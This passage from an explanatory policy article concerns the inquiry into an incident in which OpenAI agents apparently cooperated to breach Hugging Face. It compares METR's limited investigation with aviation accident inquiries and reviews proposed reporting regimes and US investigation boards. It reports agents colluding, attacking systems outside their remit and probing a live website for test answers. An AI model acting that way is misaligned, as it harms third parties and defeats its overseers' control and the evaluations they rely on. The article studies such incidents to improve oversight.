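Critics replied that an inquiry isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the dates and questions, can cut the text, and decides whether to invite the investigators back. In their view, OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny without submitting to it. One critic thought METR should have withdrawn when it couldn't get the earlier transcripts, which might have shown how the agents began to cooperate.

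The critics are right that the inquiry was not independent, and much of their evidence comes from METR's own description of its terms. The argument for withdrawing is weaker, because if METR had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked, which METR's evidence contradicts. Refusing might have pressured OpenAI to offer better terms, but no law required it to offer any.

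The inquiry also fell short of METR's own standard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR got the interviews but couldn't run the main research model, which OpenAI said it had closed even to its own researchers. METR had said a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, which this one did.

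### Comparison with an air accident inquiry

| | Air accident inquiry under ICAO's rules | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The country where the aircraft came down | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope | The investigating authority | OpenAI |
| Who controls the evidence | The investigator-in-charge | OpenAI, which supplied data on request |
| Role of the manufacturer or developer | Its advisers work under the investigator's control | It held the data and commented on drafts |
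| Who decides what the report contains | The authority, which must include or append comments from the countries involved | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Time | A preliminary report in 30 days if public interest is high, and a final report within a year if possible | Six days on site, with a report 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident |
| Follow-up | Recipients of recommendations have 90 days to respond | None, because remedies were out of scope |

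Air accident investigators are less self-sufficient than the table suggests. They too rely on manufacturers' engineers and keep some evidence confidential. But the investigating authority decides what to examine and publish, and the manufacturer can't end the inquiry by withdrawing its cooperation. METR's report is closer to a preliminary report than a final one, so it would be unfair to blame METR for leaving causes unexplained after six days. Nobody has a duty to write the final report, which is a more serious problem.

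Hugging Face provided a partial check on OpenAI because it had its own records. It published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did, and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over two and a half days. This kind of check would be missing if an AI company damaged only its own systems.

State prosecutors can demand more than METR could. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve documents. But prosecutors investigate whether someone broke the law, so employees have reason to tell them as little as possible.

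### Learning from air crash investigators

Carl Macrae, who studied how airlines handle near misses, has tried to apply aviation's methods to other fields. In 2014 he and Charles Vincent, a patient-safety researcher, argued that England's health service needed a permanent body like the air accident investigators. It would be independent of hospitals and regulators, and would look for lessons across the whole system without assigning blame. England set up such a body in 2017.

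Macrae later analysed the Uber crash in Tempe and sorted the sources of risk into structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural categories. Investigators who applied these categories to the OpenAI incident would ask about on-call staffing and any pressure to restart the tests, as well as what the agents did.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, focuses on the agent. An incident may be caused by how developers built and trained the system, the situation it encountered, or its reasoning. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used.

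The agents' training, their situation and their reasoning probably all contributed to this incident. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for similar behaviour. The agents faced impossible tasks, received messages urging them to cooperate, and reasoned from a false assumption about the scorer. METR had good evidence about the situation and the reasoning, but the terms of its inquiry kept it from investigating the training. It could therefore explain what led these agents to attack far better than it could explain why OpenAI had produced agents that would do so.

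### Finding out that something happened

Nobody can investigate an incident that stays secret. METR had already documented 44 cases at four companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It relied on information that the companies volunteered.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI policy research organization GovAI, finds that existing laws did little in this case. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

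GovAI wants companies to report near misses, and to report incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use as well as after release. It recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, and rules about which records companies must keep. Companies would also have to plan repairs and share what they learned, and regulators would check that they made the repairs.

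Reporting near misses would have mattered most in this case, because OpenAI learned of its role in the breach only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had already found the intruder. A House bill introduced in June would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If the 27 June alert had counted as a discovery, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the breach. If the seven days had started on 5 July, it would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. Even the earlier report would have helped only if someone in government had understood it and acted within a week.

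The organizations involved in an accident may also report it voluntarily. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) describes an October test in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, for answers that did not exist. Both organizations published accounts of what had gone wrong. Neely argues that each was candid because it knew the other would publish, and that private record-keeping often comes before regulation, as it did in shipping and electrical safety.

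That second point also shows the weakness of voluntary reporting. Companies have the most reason to disclose an incident when an outsider already knows about it. OpenAI did not publicly describe the May activity until August, after the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to its agents.

The technology industry has proposed SAFE, a confidential exchange for such cases. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened a draft for public comment on 4 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, companies would report incidents and near misses, analyse them together and publish guidance, and no single vendor would control the findings. More than 120 organizations belong to the alliance behind SAFE, but it appears to have still been a proposal in late November. SAFE resembles aviation's confidential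 reporting system, except that pilots gain some protection from punishment by reporting their own mistakes, while a company that reports to SAFE mainly gives competitors useful information.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international version on 28 October. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and test ways to share information securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong compared this to aviation, but an intrusion can involve machines in several countries, so an inquiry could not simply be assigned to the country where the accident happened.

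### A permanent investigator

Two bills in Congress would create an American board to investigate such incidents. Both appear to be at an early stage.

Senator Edward Markey's bill is closer to the aviation model. The president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation. The board would have no regulatory role, but it could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The subpoena power would address the main weakness of METR's inquiry. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting near misses. It would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Hugging Face may not count as either, so it is unclear whether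 the board could have investigated this case.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in the House on 18 November by a Republican and a Democrat, would put a board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would have no enforcement power and would not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It could open an investigation only by majority vote, under published criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

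Placing the board inside an agency is risky. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, created a Cyber Safety Review Board modelled partly on the NTSB. That board had no subpoena power, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A board created by law would be harder to close, but it might still have to investigate CISA's own decisions.

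A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy instead focuses on blame. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, but it could also make employees reluctant to record what they notice, because a record like that of the 27 June alert would help show what the company knew.

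Aviation handles the same conflict by keeping safety inquiries separate from prosecutions. GovAI suggests piloting a "safe harbor" that would protect companies that report early and candidly. Legislators would have to decide how broad to make that protection, because if it is too broad, a company could escape liability for a known danger just by reporting it.
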